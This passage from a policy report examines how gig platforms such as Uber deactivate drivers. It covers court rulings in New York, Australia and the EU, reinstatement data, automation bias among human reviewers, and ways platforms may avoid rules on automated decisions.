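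The city replied that the exceptions dealt with this by letting companies act at once on serious safety concerns. It also said that drivers had lost their livelihoods over thin evidence and false or discriminatory reviews. The exceptions do address much of the safety argument about the first few days, but less of it afterwards, when a company would have to show just cause for a removal based on one person's word.

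On 21 July 2026, Judge Gregory Woods of the federal court in Manhattan granted the companies a preliminary injunction, which stops the city from enforcing the law while the lawsuits continue. Wiessner (2026), in *Uber, Lyft Win Court Block on NYC Law Requiring Notice Before Firing*, reports this as a ruling that the law is unconstitutional, but in the passage Wiessner quotes, the judge found only that the companies are "likely to succeed" in showing that it is.

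The judge relied on the US Constitution's Contracts Clause, which limits how far states and cities can interfere with existing contracts. Uber's contract lets it deactivate a driver without notice for a serious breach, and the judge found that the law probably "substantially impairs" such contracts (Mealey's, *Judge Grants Injunction To Uber, Lyft*, 2026). A city can sometimes justify such interference by pursuing a broad public interest, but he thought this law protected only "a narrow class of drivers". *Amicus Brief* (Shapiro, Burrus and Dieterle, 2026) also quotes his finding that the council had not considered the effects on passengers and pedestrians.

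The law was more vulnerable because it let drivers whom the companies had removed since July 2019 ask for reconsideration. Shapiro and colleagues, who support the companies, say this rewrites contracts up to seven years after the parties agreed to them. The department denied that the law was retroactive. It said that companies would only have to respond to new requests, could put a driver on a waiting list, and would owe no back pay for the old removals.

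None of this reasoning depends on whether software or a person made the decision. A narrower law that only required a human to decide might interfere less with the contracts, because the companies could keep their own grounds for removing workers. The injunction is therefore weak evidence about whether American cities can require human decisions, but it does show that a court can block a law meant to slow these decisions before it has slowed any.

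The city has asked the Second Circuit, the federal appeals court for New York, to lift the injunction. It argues that the judge was wrong about the contract claims, according to *NYC Asks 2nd Circ. To Greenlight Uber, Lyft Deactivation Law* (Atkins, 2026). Unions and workers' advocates filed a brief supporting the city in late September (Smith, 2026). The appeal was still pending on 4 November, when the Manhattan Institute, a free-market think tank, published its brief supporting the companies.

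### The new international convention

In June 2026 the International Labour Organization (ILO), the UN agency for work, adopted Convention No. 193 on decent work in the platform economy. Simet and Bacciarelli hope it will set a minimum standard for gig workers worldwide. A convention binds only the countries that ratify it, which must then carry it out through their own laws, so a driver can't simply rely on it against Uber.

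The convention also can't have taken effect yet. Under the ILO's usual rules, a convention enters into force a year after two countries have ratified it, which would be the summer of 2027 at the earliest. In late November, Human Rights Watch was still urging EU governments to ratify it, and most of those governments had not implemented the Directive they agreed to two years earlier.

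## Are workers still being removed, and does review put mistakes right?

Platforms are still removing workers while governments argue over these rules. In Chicago alone, Uber and Lyft remove thousands of drivers a year, and fewer than one in 25 of them get back on the apps. That figure is hard to interpret because nobody outside the companies knows how many of the removals were mistakes. Independently reviewed cases are better evidence, and in many of them the company's decision turned out to be wrong or unfair.

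Most of the published counts come from the United States, where the GDPR and the Directive don't apply. These counts give some idea of how well platforms correct their own mistakes when the law requires little of them, but they can't show whether European law works.

### How many drivers lose their accounts?

Chicago has unusually good records because ride-hailing drivers there need a city licence. Journalists at DePaul University obtained the records through a freedom-of-information request. NBC Chicago's *Heartbreaking* reports their finding that 20,659 drivers lost this licence between 2019 and 2024 after Uber or Lyft deactivated them. Only about 760 of those drivers (3.7%) got it back.

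In *Rideshare Drivers Want a Fair Hearing Before Losing Their Jobs*, Walk-Morris (2026) reports a newer count, also from city data, of more than 30,000 removals, with fewer than 4% of the drivers reinstated. If this count continues the same series, the companies removed over 9,000 drivers in less than two years after 2024, which would be faster than the earlier average of about 3,400 a year.

NBC Chicago also reports that the number of licences lost rose by 1,300% over the earlier period. Some of that rise may come from better reporting. A drivers' organiser told the station that the companies had only started sharing these data with the city in the previous six years.

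Chicago's licensing rule means that a mistaken deactivation does more harm to the driver. When one company deactivates her, the city immediately suspends her licence, so she can't drive for any other ride-hailing app either. Ceresa Cohran, a single mother with a rating of 4.92, lost her Uber account overnight in April 2024. She needed three weeks to find out that a passenger had accused her of spitting, which she denies. Lyft then removed her too, and told her it had no information about the incident. She sued, and now drives for Uber again after a settlement, but by then she had lost her car and nearly lost her house. Chicago passed this law to protect passengers, but here it extends one company's decision to the whole trade instead of slowing it.

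Uber says it permanently deactivated fewer than 2% of its New York drivers in the first half of 2025, mostly for fraud and safety incidents, according to Documented's *New Report Reveals Uber and Lyft's 'Unfair' Driver Deactivation Practices*. Work-Bites' *NYC App-Based Drivers* puts this at about 1,500 people, based on roughly 80,000 active drivers in the city. The judge who blocked Local Law 52 used a lower figure of 1% a year, according to Legal Newsline's *NYC blocked from looking over Uber's, Lyft's shoulders*. Both figures can be right only if the actual share for those six months was well below 2%.

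Surveys of drivers produce much higher numbers. For *Fired by an App* (2023), the civil rights organisation Asian Law Caucus and the drivers' group Rideshare Drivers United surveyed 810 drivers in California. About two thirds said that Uber or Lyft had deactivated them at some point. This doesn't contradict Uber's 2%, because the survey included temporary blocks and covered each driver's whole time on the apps. The survey also probably overstates the problem, because one that reaches drivers through a drivers' group will find many who have lost an account. Rideshare Drivers United's president told CalMatters, a Californian news site, that deactivation is new members' second concern, after pay.

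Europe has very little comparable data. Uber's figure of 126 drivers covers only one company, one year and one reason. The evaluations that the Directive requires every two years could eventually produce better counts, but platforms would not have to publish them.

| Place and period | What the figure counts | Removals | Reinstatement rate | Origin |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Chicago, 2019–2024 | Drivers who lost their city licence after a deactivation | 20,659 | 3.7% of removals | City records, in NBC Chicago |
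| Chicago, reported September 2026 | Drivers removed from ride-hailing platforms | Over 30,000 | Under 4% of removals | City data, in Walk-Morris |
| New York, January–June 2025 | Permanent deactivations by Uber | Under 2% of its drivers | Not given | Uber, in Documented |
| Europe, 2021 | Deactivations by Uber for low ratings | 126 | Not given | Uber |

None of these figures comes with the number of drivers who appealed.

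### What does a reinstatement rate of 4% mean?

A 4% reinstatement rate is compatible with excellent review, poor review or review that is too generous, depending on how many removals were mistakes. With 30,000 removals, that rate means 1,200 reinstatements. If 4% of the removals were mistakes, the companies could have corrected every mistake. If 10% were mistakes, there were 3,000, so the companies corrected at most 40% and left at least 1,800 people wrongly shut out. If only 2% were mistakes, the companies must have reinstated at least 600 drivers whom they had been right to remove.

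The rate is a share of all removals, so it also doesn't show whether the other drivers appealed and lost or never appealed. Some may not have appealed because they had found other work, knew they were guilty, or couldn't work out how.

An independent audit could settle much of this. The auditors would take a random sample of all removals, including those where the driver never complained, and mix in flagged cases where the company took no action. They would decide each case without knowing the company's decision. With 1,000 removals in the sample and an error rate of 10%, the estimated error rate would be accurate to within about two percentage points. Reviewing those removals at two hours each would take one person about a year. The auditors would also need to know how many drivers appealed, how long they waited, and whether reinstated drivers attracted new complaints. Some cases would stay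 unresolved, such as those where a passenger alleges an assault, the driver denies it and nothing was recorded.

The companies hold nearly all of this information. New York's consumer and worker protection department has complained that Lyft was not forthcoming about its internal standards, according to the news site Documented. The lack of data has also hurt the drivers' side in court. The judge who blocked Local Law 52 noted that the city had not shown how many of Uber's removals were wrongful.

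### Mistakes that human reviewers made

Uber says that its "detection systems" may flag a driver first, but that it deactivates no one without a human review. The company said this in Chicago in June 2026, after a television station confronted it with a series of wrongful removals. It blamed those errors on a human reviewer, according to ABC7 Chicago's *More Chicago-area rideshare drivers reinstated after investigation into deactivation complaints* (2026).

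ABC7 Chicago's reports began in April with a driver who had a paper provisional licence. Uber told the station that a human had "mistakenly determined the document was fraudulent". The driver was off the platform for three months before Uber apologised and paid her an estimate of what she could have earned (ABC7 Chicago, *Uber deactivation blunder*).

Other drivers then contacted the station. Moises Butron had sent Uber a new licence that lacked his middle initial, because the initial isn't on his birth certificate. Valorie Maloney's new licence had her married name on it. Uber had treated both cases as fraud, but reinstated the drivers after the reporters passed on their documents. Joe Covington had been trying to get his account back since 2022. Uber says his vehicle inspection form contained altered dates, which he denies, but it let him return because it had banned him under older policies.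 Most of the other drivers whose cases the station sent to Uber have also got their accounts back.

People with good documents are more likely to call a reporter, so these cases are weak evidence of how common such mistakes are. They are better evidence about the appeals process, because a changed surname is easy to check and the drivers had already argued their cases to the company. The main change was that a journalist was now asking about them. ABC7 Chicago also reports that Uber is strengthening its process so that drivers can request additional reviews.

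If Uber's description is accurate, the company uses human reviewers in Illinois even though the state has no equivalent of Europe's Article 22. That fits Narayanan and Kapoor's expectation that market forces will be the main reason people stay involved. But the reviewers involved in these cases got them wrong.

### What are the reviewers allowed to consider?

Platforms publish little about how many reviewers they have or how long each case takes, but Lyft gives some detail about its procedure. Its safety team contacts the person who complained and any witnesses, and looks at messages and route data. If the driver appeals, another member of the same team reviews the evidence, according to Work-Bites. Lyft told NBC Chicago that it may reactivate a driver if new evidence would change the original decision. This rule is reasonable when drivers know what they are accused of, but a driver like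 Cohran, whom Lyft removed without any information about the incident, can hardly know what evidence to send.

An Australian case shows a review in much more detail. Umair Ayyub, a driver in Canberra, had completed over 18,000 passenger trips for Uber and then 5,856 deliveries for Uber Eats. In July 2025 Uber Eats deactivated him because his satisfaction rating had fallen below 85%. HCAMag's *Uber Eats ordered to reinstate driver as automated dismissal fails Fair Work* describes how Australia's employment tribunal criticised the process in detail.

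The process was automated up to and including the preliminary deactivation notice, which warned Ayyub that he was about to lose his account. A review team in the Philippines or India then read his response but could consider only five prescribed matters. He had written about parking in Canberra, the traffic, and the difficulty of delivering to apartment buildings. None of these was on the list, so even a careful and sympathetic reviewer would have had to ignore them.

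The rating was weak evidence. Customers and merchants could only give a thumbs-up or thumbs-down, and they rated just 7.2% of his deliveries. He had 20 negative ratings in his last 100 rated trips before the notice, and nine of the 20 came without a reason. If the 7.2% rate held during that time, those 100 rated trips represent about 1,400 deliveries, so he lost his account over negative ratings on about 1.4% of them.

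Uber Eats also required 85% approval across a courier's last ten rated trips, which allows only one thumbs-down. It had not told its couriers about this test. If ratings are independent of each other, a courier who pleases 90% of the people who rate him would still get two or more bad ratings in a given set of ten about 26% of the time. A reviewer who understood this would treat a single failed set as nearly meaningless.

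After his final warning, Ayyub's rating rose to 85.7%, above the threshold. But the system also counted older ratings, including some from before the company told him about the standard, and these kept his overall score too low.

Drivers in California describe similar limits on reviewers. They told CalMatters that they first seem to be talking to bots, and then reach agents who work from a script, appear to be in another country and rarely have the power to help. These are the drivers' impressions rather than company records, but they are consistent with what the Australian tribunal found and with Uber's failure to show what its team in Kraków had contributed.

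### Why reviewers tend to agree with the software

A reviewer with full authority may still defer to the machine. Psychologists call this automation bias, and most of the good experiments on it come from medicine.

Dratsch and colleagues (2023), in *Automation Bias in Mammography*, asked 27 radiologists to classify 50 mammograms using suggestions that supposedly came from an AI system. The researchers had deliberately made 12 of the suggestions wrong. The least experienced radiologists classified about 80% of the images correctly when the suggestion was right, but only about 20% when it was wrong. The most experienced group's accuracy fell from 82% to 46%.

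Training may not be enough to prevent this. Qazi and colleagues (2025), in *Automation Bias in Large Language Model Assisted Diagnostic Reasoning Among AI-Trained Physicians*, gave 44 doctors in Pakistan written cases and suggestions from a chatbot. All had taken a course that covered how to assess chatbot output critically. Doctors who were given some suggestions with planted errors scored about 73% on average, compared with 85% for those given none.

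But human reviewers do not always defer to an algorithm. *A Case for Humans-in-the-Loop* (De-Arteaga, Fogliato and Chouldechova, 2020) studied an American child-welfare hotline where a technical fault had produced wrong risk scores for some families. Staff were less likely to follow the recommendation when the score was wrong. They had information about the family from the call and official records, so they could notice when a score made no sense.

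None of these people was reviewing deactivations, so the percentages don't apply to that work. Checking a surname is easier than reading a mammogram, but a reviewer with a long queue has less time than a radiologist in an experiment. The hotline study suggests that independent information is very important. Uber Eats restricted reviewers to five matters, which removed much of what might have led them to disagree with the score.

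The Dutch data protection authority similarly says, in its 2025 consultation document on meaningful human intervention, that time pressure and an unclear computer interface can undermine a review. A company's review could therefore fall short even if its reviewers are formally allowed to overrule the software. Ayyub's reviewers would probably also have failed the Spanish authority's test, because they could not consider all the relevant data.

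A platform could measure how much its reviewers defer to the software by adding cases with known errors to their queue and counting how many they catch. This would be more informative than the rate at which reviewers overrule the software, because a low rate could also mean that the software is usually right.

### California's undefined appeal

California's Proposition 22 promises drivers an appeal but doesn't specify what it must involve. Voters approved the ballot measure in 2020, after a $205 million campaign whose lead backer was Uber. It lets companies such as Uber and DoorDash treat their drivers as contractors, and in return promises the drivers several benefits, including "mandatory contractual rights and appeal processes". CalMatters has found that no state agency is responsible for enforcing the measure.

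Rideshare Drivers United sued Uber in San Francisco Superior Court on 20 April 2026, according to *Rideshare Drivers United Sues Uber* (Wallace, 2026). The group says Uber has never provided the appeals process that voters were promised. It wants the court to declare this statewide and to give thousands of deactivated drivers a chance to appeal. It also seeks reactivation and back pay for drivers whom Uber removed unfairly, the Los Angeles Times reports in *New lawsuit alleges Uber is violating drivers' rights. Here's how*. Its lawyer, Shannon Liss-Riordan, also argues that Uber has not met the conditions for treating drivers as contractors.

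One of the drivers at the group's press conference, Devins Baker, had given about 18,000 rides and had a rating of 4.96 when Uber deactivated him just before Christmas 2024. Uber accused him of reckless driving in an automated message. It did not identify the ride, so he can only guess that the complaint came from a passenger without a seat belt who fell off the seat when Baker braked hard.

Uber calls the lawsuit baseless. It says it gives every deactivated driver a reason and offers a review, and that a person evaluates each appeal. It described this process in a blog post a few days before the group announced the case.

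The two accounts conflict less than they seem to, because a real person could evaluate each appeal by following a script, without the power to reach a different result. The court may therefore have to decide whether an "appeal process" requires only a human reviewer or one who can change the outcome. Proposition 22 doesn't specify which, and a court could reasonably hold that companies may design the process as they like. The Directive's rule on human decisions has a similar gap, but the Directive is more specific about appeals.

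In early May 2026 the case was still at its first stage, and no court had tested either side's version of events. It may take a long time. A separate wage case that the state and three cities brought against Uber has a trial deadline of December 2027.

### Australia lets a tribunal decide

Since 26 February 2025, gig workers in Australia have been able to challenge a deactivation at the Fair Work Commission, the national employment tribunal. If the tribunal finds the deactivation unfair, it can order the platform to reactivate the worker and restore lost pay. Platforms are also supposed to follow an official deactivation code, which covers warnings, reasons and the worker's chance to respond.

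Workers have won a good number of these cases. In Ayyub's case, a three-member bench ordered his reactivation on 10 April 2026 and found that the company should restore his lost pay. The bench held that the code requires the platform to weigh the relevant considerations, "a judgment which would need to be made by a human actor". Australia's requirement for human judgment thus comes from the wording of its code, without a general ban on automated decisions.

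The Fair Work Commission also ordered Uber to reactivate drivers in *Shahid Mansoor v Rasier Pacific Pty Ltd* (2025) and *Sajid Saleem Warraich v Rasier Pacific Pty Ltd Trading AS Uber* (2025). It did the same for a Mr Al Hussein, who had driven for Uber since 2016 (Fair Work Commission, 2025). Amazon lost in *Gopal Bandameeda v Amazon Commercial Services Pty Ltd* (2025). In January 2026, the commission ordered Uber Eats to take back a Mr Khan (Fair Work Commission, 2026). In May 2026, it ordered Uber to reinstate a driver whom passengers had accused of dangerous driving, because Uber had told him too little about the complaints and had not investigated them properly (Sadler, 2026, *Uber ordered to reinstate driver accused of dangerous driving*).

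In two other cases, Uber restored the driver's account before the tribunal ruled. Uber reactivated Mohammad Hotak after he filed his claim, then argued that there was nothing left to decide. According to Mondaq, the bench rejected this argument, so a platform can't avoid a ruling by restoring the account at the last moment. In *Mohammad Shareef Hotak v Rasier Pacific Pty Ltd* (2025), the Fair Work Commission formally ordered his reactivation and told the parties to work out his lost pay. In March 2026, the Fair Work Commission (2026) ordered lost pay for another driver whose account Uber had already restored. The prospect of a hearing may have prompted Uber to reconsider both cases, though it might have done so anyway.

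The tribunal sometimes rules against drivers. It dismissed a claim from a man with over 16,000 trips whom Uber had removed after reports of substance abuse, according to *Application by the Applicant* (2026), a summary on Fair Work Mate, a site that covers the tribunal's decisions. Other summaries on the site describe a driver who lost after two riders said he had asked for payment outside the app, and one whom Uber had removed after three complaints about his driving. Some workers can't get a hearing on fairness. The tribunal turned away a driver with less than six months on the platform, and another whose account Uber had closed in 2020, before the scheme began.

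That makes nine wins, three losses on the merits and two claims outside the scheme. These numbers don't give a success rate, because published rulings leave out cases that settle, and most cases probably settle. Mansoor's application is number 141 for 2025, so if the tribunal numbers claims in order, workers filed at least 141 that year. The tribunal's quarterly statistics don't list deactivation claims separately.

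Ordinary dismissals make a useful comparison. Employees filed 4,841 unfair dismissal claims in the last quarter of 2025, and the tribunal finalised 4,030 without ruling on the merits or on jurisdiction, according to the Fair Work Commission's *Report to the Fair Work Ombudsman Oct-Dec 2025*. It found 33 dismissals unfair and ordered reinstatement in only six of them. When gig workers win, the tribunal usually orders the platform to reactivate them. One likely reason is that an account is easier to restore than a job. A sacked employee may have to return to a manager who dislikes her and a job that somebody else now has, whereas a driver only needs to be able to log in.

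Courts in Amsterdam ordered no reinstatement in any case that Uber defended, but they were mostly deciding what information the drivers were entitled to. The Australian tribunal could rule directly on whether the removal was fair, and could reverse it.

Its help still takes months. Ayyub waited nine months from his deactivation to the order, and Hotak more than five. Another driver was off Uber for about eight months, from November 2025 to July 2026, and received A$10,609.53 for lost pay, according to Fair Work Mate. That is just over A$300 a week, although he was also working for a rival app.

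Representation also seems to matter. Two earlier applicants argued their own cases, and the tribunal found the 85% threshold reasonable. Ayyub lost at first too, but on appeal he had a union and a barrister, who raised points that nobody had put to the tribunal before.

The tribunal may also struggle to keep up. Correspondence released by DEWR, the Australian employment department, shows that unfair dismissal claims in January 2026 were 38% above the three-year average for that month. Its writer also expected the tribunal's total workload to grow by more than 70% over the three years to mid-2026. The Fair Work Commission's *General Manager statement* (2026) mentions budget limits, more people representing themselves, and the spread of generative AI tools that help people with their claims. The same technology that makes it easy to remove workers may therefore make it easier for them to object,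 but people still have to decide the cases.

### Seattle's law is still only half in force

Seattle's ordinance on deactivation took effect on 1 January 2025 and, as written, is stricter than anything in California. A company must investigate fairly before it deactivates a worker, unless the worker has committed egregious misconduct or another law requires immediate removal. It must show that a violation more likely than not occurred, apply its rules consistently and keep penalties proportionate, according to the Seattle Office of Labor Standards' *What Deactivation Rights can the Office of Labor Standards enforce?* Temporary blocks also count as deactivations, according to the office's *App-Based Worker Deactivation Rights Ordinance Resources*.

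The city can't yet enforce the most important parts of the law. Until 31 May 2027, it may check only whether a company followed certain procedures, not whether it had a permissible reason for the removal, according to the Seattle Office of Labor Standards' complaint page, *Deactivation Compliant*. If an app blocks a courier over a false accusation, she can complain that the company skipped a required step. But if the company followed every step and still reached the wrong conclusion, the city can't yet investigate that mistake.

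Seattle's law has survived its first challenge, unlike New York's. Uber and Instacart asked a district court for an injunction. The court refused, and a federal appeals panel upheld the refusal, according to the Seattle Office of Labor Standards' March announcement, *App-Based Worker Deactivation Rights Ordinance Stands Against a Challenge by Uber* (2026).

Companies also have to send the city aggregated data every quarter, with the first report due by 31 July 2025, according to the Seattle Office of Labor Standards' *App-Based Worker Deactivation Rights Ordinance*. If those reports list removals, challenges and reversals separately, and the city publishes them, anyone could calculate the share of challenges that succeed in Seattle, which isn't possible from Chicago's figures.

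## How have platforms changed their decisions in response to the rules?

Uber promises human review more firmly in the EU than in the US, and it says privacy law stops it from running some automated checks in Europe. These are the best public signs that law has changed how a platform makes decisions, but both come from Uber. Platforms can also keep a decision fast and automatic by changing it so that it no longer fits a rule's definition. The best-documented way is to let software block a worker's account and have a person decide later whether to close it.

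### What Uber promises in different countries

If Uber's practices differ between countries in line with their laws, that is the best available evidence that law caused a change, because Uber's commercial reasons for using reviewers are much the same everywhere. A change over time within one country is weaker evidence, because Uber's software, staff and business also change over the same years.

On the Irish help page that also carries its *Maryland Driver Deactivation Policy*, Uber promises that "there will always be a manual human review" to protect drivers from unfair treatment and false reports. It makes the same promise to drivers in Portugal and, in *Understanding why drivers can lose access to their accounts*, to drivers in Italy. In the US, Uber's *Colorado Deactivation and Suspension Policy* (2026) contains only the looser statement that "manual reviews will always play a role".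 Uber also tells drivers in Europe that they "will" be able to request a review of most long blocks, while it tells drivers in the US that they "should" be able to.

Uber's passage on human involvement for Ghana matches its European one almost word for word, except that it promises a manual review only "where possible". Someone at Uber must have edited that sentence in one of the two versions, so the difference is unlikely to come from translation or from two teams writing separately.

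In Britain, Uber uses a third version, promising "meaningful human review at all stages of our investigation process" in *Understanding why drivers lose account access*. Uber was already using these words in May 2025, a month before Parliament passed the act that loosened Britain's rules on automated decisions, and was still using them in June 2026. So the looser law didn't lead Uber to withdraw the promise, at least in its first year.

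The wording matches the law only loosely. Uber gives drivers in Australia and Hong Kong the looser American statement, although Australia's deactivation code has called for human judgment since February 2025. In the US, Uber's sentence was the same in July 2025 (Uber, 2025) as in February 2026.

A company's own description is also weak proof of what it does. Uber's account of its review process convinced a Dutch court in 2021, but not the appeal court two years later. A help page is even weaker evidence, since its claims aren't tested in court. The American statement may understate Uber's use of human review, because the company told a Chicago television station that it deactivates nobody without one. The written policies could therefore differ between Dublin and Denver even if the same team handled cases from both cities in the same way.

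Uber also doesn't say in its European promise when the review happens. "Always" could mean before the block, during it or after a complaint, and Uber reserves the right on the same pages to remove access without notice. It offers a review on request only for blocks longer than seven days that the worker can't resolve alone. A courier blocked by the software for six days couldn't request a review under that policy, although the GDPR would probably entitle her to one.

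Company logs would resolve much of this question, but Uber has published no such data. If the typical gap between a fraud flag and a block were 40 minutes in Ireland and two seconds in Texas for the same kind of flag, the difference would be hard to explain without the law.

### Automated checks that Uber doesn't run in Europe

In the 24 August 2026 version of its privacy notice, Uber (2026) marks some uses of data with an asterisk and says it does not carry them out in the European Economic Area, the UK or Switzerland because of data protection and other laws there, including the GDPR.

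One of these is a system that predicts which drivers and passengers might come into conflict and helps keep them apart. Another is an automated check that a profile photo shows a real person, hasn't been digitally altered, and isn't linked to another account. The asterisk comes at the end of a sentence that also describes an automated check of driving licences, so it may cover both checks.

If the photo check software flags a driver's picture, Uber's agents review it by hand and may deactivate the account. Uber says that European drivers avoid one source of these flags because of the law, which is prevention in the strict sense. This is Uber's own statement, but a false one would be risky because a regulator could check it during an investigation.

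The effect is limited, because Uber still uses algorithms and machine learning to look for fraud in Europe, and still asks European drivers for a selfie to confirm who is driving. The notice also has no asterisk beside Uber's practice of comparing drivers' identity documents, profile photos and selfies with one another to find duplicate accounts and people it has already removed. Uber lists biometric data among the data it uses for this. Once countries have written the Directive into law, its ban on identifying workers by comparing their faces with a database may force Uber to stop or change the practice. A new asterisk there would be good evidence that the Directive had an effect.

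The clearest changes to appeals are in American states and cities that have their own laws:

| Place | Time to request a review | Uber's deadline for answering |
|---|---|---|
| Colorado | 30 days | 14 days, unless circumstances outside its control require more |
| Seattle (couriers) | 90 days | 14 days, with written evidence |
| Maryland and Virginia, from January 2027 | Not given | Generally 15 days, with one possible extension of 15 days |
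| UK | Four months | Not given |
| Ireland and Italy | Not given | Not given |

Uber says its Colorado, Maryland and Virginia terms follow state law, and it accepts that drivers can enforce them as part of their contracts. In Maryland and Virginia, it will uphold a deactivation only if the evidence shows that a serious enough violation more likely than not occurred. Under Uber's *Seattle Deactivation Challenge Procedure Policy*, a member of staff will consider whatever the courier sends. Uber's general promises include none of these details, so the local laws very probably caused them. However, these terms affect how mistakes are corrected and don't require anyone to look at a case before Uber blocks the account.

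Uber has also improved appeals without citing a law as the reason. It announced an expanded "Review Center" in its American app, where drivers can see why they lost their accounts, send recordings and ask for another review. Uber may have done this to keep good drivers, improve its reputation or discourage legislation.

### When a score is already the decision

A company can try to avoid Article 22 of the GDPR by splitting a decision in two, so that the software produces only a score or a flag and somebody else then acts on it. The EU's Court of Justice (CJEU) dealt with this in December 2023, in a credit-scoring case known as SCHUFA, after the German credit agency involved.

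In *OQ v Land Hessen* (CJEU, 2023), a bank had refused a loan to a person known as OQ after the credit agency SCHUFA gave them a poor score. OQ wanted to know how SCHUFA had calculated the score. SCHUFA argued that it had only supplied a number and that the bank had made the decision.

The dispute was about whether a credit score could be a decision at all (Verfassungsblog, 2023). Nobody disputed that software had produced the score or that refusing credit was serious enough for Article 22.

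The court held that a credit score can itself count as an automated decision if the third party that receives it "draws strongly" on it when deciding whether to make, carry out or end a contract. The German court that referred the case had found that a poor score led to a refusal in almost all cases. Law360's *Major EU AI Banking Ruling Will Reverberate Across Sectors* quotes the court's concern that companies could otherwise circumvent Article 22 and leave a gap in legal protection. OQ could then have got no explanation from SCHUFA, which would not have counted as having decided anything, or from the bank, which would not have known the formula. According to Bristows' *Who is making the (automated) decisions?*, the court also confirmed that Article 22 is a prohibition in principle.

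Platforms are in a similar position, with a fraud program in place of SCHUFA and a reviewer in place of the bank. But the program and the reviewer usually belong to the same company, so a platform could argue that the ruling covers only cases with three parties, which the court referred to in its reasoning. It would be surprising if a court excused a platform for that reason alone, because a worker needs protection from an empty review just as much when the reviewer works for the company that runs the program.

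If a platform's software flags 1,000 drivers and staff close 970 of the accounts, that looks like "almost all cases", and a court could treat each flag as the decision. That argument is much weaker if staff close only 600. But the rate alone doesn't show how much staff relied on the flags, because the software might be accurate. A reviewer who phones every driver and checks the trips isn't drawing strongly on the flag, even if she agrees with it 97% of the time.

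If the flag counts as the decision, the driver can ask how the software produced it. This would help in cases like those in Amsterdam, where one driver lost the right to an explanation because a human had really made the decision. But the ruling doesn't ban such flags, because the exceptions to Article 22 still apply.

The Directive goes further by covering systems that "take or support" decisions, so a worker doesn't have to show that the reviewer relied strongly on the software. Even if staff rejected half the flags, the system would have supported the decisions based on the other half, and the platform would have to explain those decisions to the workers affected. The preamble adds that the platform keeps its duties even if another company runs the software for it.

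But those words determine which systems the platform must disclose, supervise and explain. Whether Article 10(5) requires a human to make a decision depends instead on how the decision affects the worker, so a person may still close an account on the software's recommendation.

### Seven ways around a definition

In the table, "documented" means that a regulator, a court or a company's published text shows the practice. It doesn't mean the company adopted the practice to avoid a rule, which is much harder to establish. The last column assumes that a country has written the Directive into its law.

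| Route | Evidence | Effect of SCHUFA | Effect of the Directive |
|---|---|---|---|
| A nominal human sign-off | Alleged | Narrows it | Narrows it |
| Software suspends, a human closes | Documented | Not needed, because the suspension is itself a decision | Closes it |
| Lower ranking, fewer offers or lower pay | Practice documented; use in place of removal only possible | May cover the score | Leaves much of it open |
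| Failed identity checks | Documented in Uber's Maryland policy | May cover a failed match | Closes it for blocks |
| Removals classed as fraud | Separate treatment documented; relabelling only possible | Little | Closes it |
| Subcontracted fleets | Only possible as a way around these rules | Fits this case well | Depends on national law |
| Leaving a country | Only possible as a response to these rules | None | None |

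In a nominal human sign-off, the software recommends a removal and an employee approves it without really considering the case. Drivers alleged that Uber did this, and the Amsterdam appeal court found only that Uber hadn't shown otherwise. The SCHUFA ruling gives workers a further argument if staff nearly always follow the score. It is still unclear how the rules apply to the many cases in between, such as when an employee spends three minutes on a file and has the authority to disagree but rarely does.

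Platforms may also use software in the review itself. Uber says in its privacy notice that it may use generative AI tools for customer support, which it says includes investigating misconduct that users report. It doesn't say whether the tools summarise evidence, suggest an outcome or only draft replies. A reviewer who read an AI-written summary of a case flagged by another program would formally be making the decision, but nearly everything she knew about the driver would have come from software. The Directive would treat such a tool as supporting the decision, so the platform would have to disclose it.

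A company can point to careful human review of every permanent account closure while automated suspensions harm workers in the first few days. The Dutch regulator documented this at Uber and counted the suspensions as decisions in their own right, though Uber is appealing. Uber described the same sequence in its defence, saying in a report carried by Euronext that it did not permanently deactivate accounts suspended for suspected fraud without human review.

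The sequence also occurs outside Europe. In slides for Minnesota, Uber (2023) said that it may suspend drivers for fraud and inform them afterwards. One of its examples was an account online on several devices at once, which could mean that two people were sharing the account or that a driver had forgotten to log out of an old phone.

Uber says that drivers in Britain often lose access temporarily while it investigates. The human review it promises "at all stages of our investigation process" may therefore begin only after a driver is blocked. The Directive clearly forbids this, because a human must also make the decision to suspend. The GDPR still allows it where the platform can show that an immediate lock was necessary for the contract.

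A platform can leave a worker's account open but rank it lower, send it fewer offers or pay it less. Suppose a courier usually makes 20 deliveries a day at €5 each. Her score falls, the app starts offering deliveries to other couriers first, and she gets only 12. She now earns €60 a day instead of €100, and she quits after two months. Because the platform never deactivated her account, she has no deactivation to appeal, and she isn't counted as a removal.

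Foodinho's scoring system in Italy shows that platforms do ration work in this way, and drivers suing Uber in Amsterdam allege that its software unlawfully sets pay and allocates rides. Neither case shows a platform cutting someone's offers because a law made removal harder. Removal can also be partial. In Colorado, Uber says a worker may lose only some "earning opportunities", such as rides but not deliveries.

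The law covers some decisions besides deactivation. Biber (2024), in *Between Humans and Machines*, notes that the Amsterdam appeal court counted deactivation, ride assignment, price calculation, driver ratings and fraud scores as automated decisions. The Directive's human-decision rule could also protect a courier who suddenly gets no offers, but probably not one who gets 10% fewer, because the platform would say it had only ranked somebody else higher.

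Requiring a person to make every decision would also be impractical here, since no employee can approve every match between a courier and a meal. Workers are still protected by information, explanations and regular checks of the system. Ranking is therefore the largest gap in the Directive's human-decision rule, and the one where outsiders would have the most trouble detecting avoidance.

Platforms have good reason to check workers' identities. The Directive's preamble describes people renting out delivery accounts to undocumented migrants and minors, and calls reliable identity checks essential. But a worker can fail a check for innocent reasons, such as bad light or a new beard, and then can't go online.

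In Maryland, such a block can fall outside the legal definition of a deactivation. Uber says that, under the state's law, a loss of access doesn't count as a deactivation if it concerns regulatory requirements or if the driver can resolve it alone. It gives failing to comply with facial recognition checks as an example. This makes sense for a driver who can retake a blurry selfie, but much less sense for one whom the software keeps failing to recognise, because she can't fix that alone. Uber's list of exceptions for Virginia is otherwise almost the same, but doesn't mention facial recognition.

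This is Uber's reading of the Maryland law, and a court may disagree with it. The company also says in its privacy notice that agents review photos its software flags as not matching. In the EU, changing the label would achieve little, because the rules in both the GDPR and the Directive depend on the effect on the worker.

Companies have a reason to use the word "fraud" broadly where a law gives them more freedom to remove workers for it, as New York's Local Law 52 would have done for repeated fraud. When a courier accepts deliveries without intending to complete them and cancels an unusually high number, Uber calls this "fraud" in Colorado and "misuse of the platform" in Ireland.

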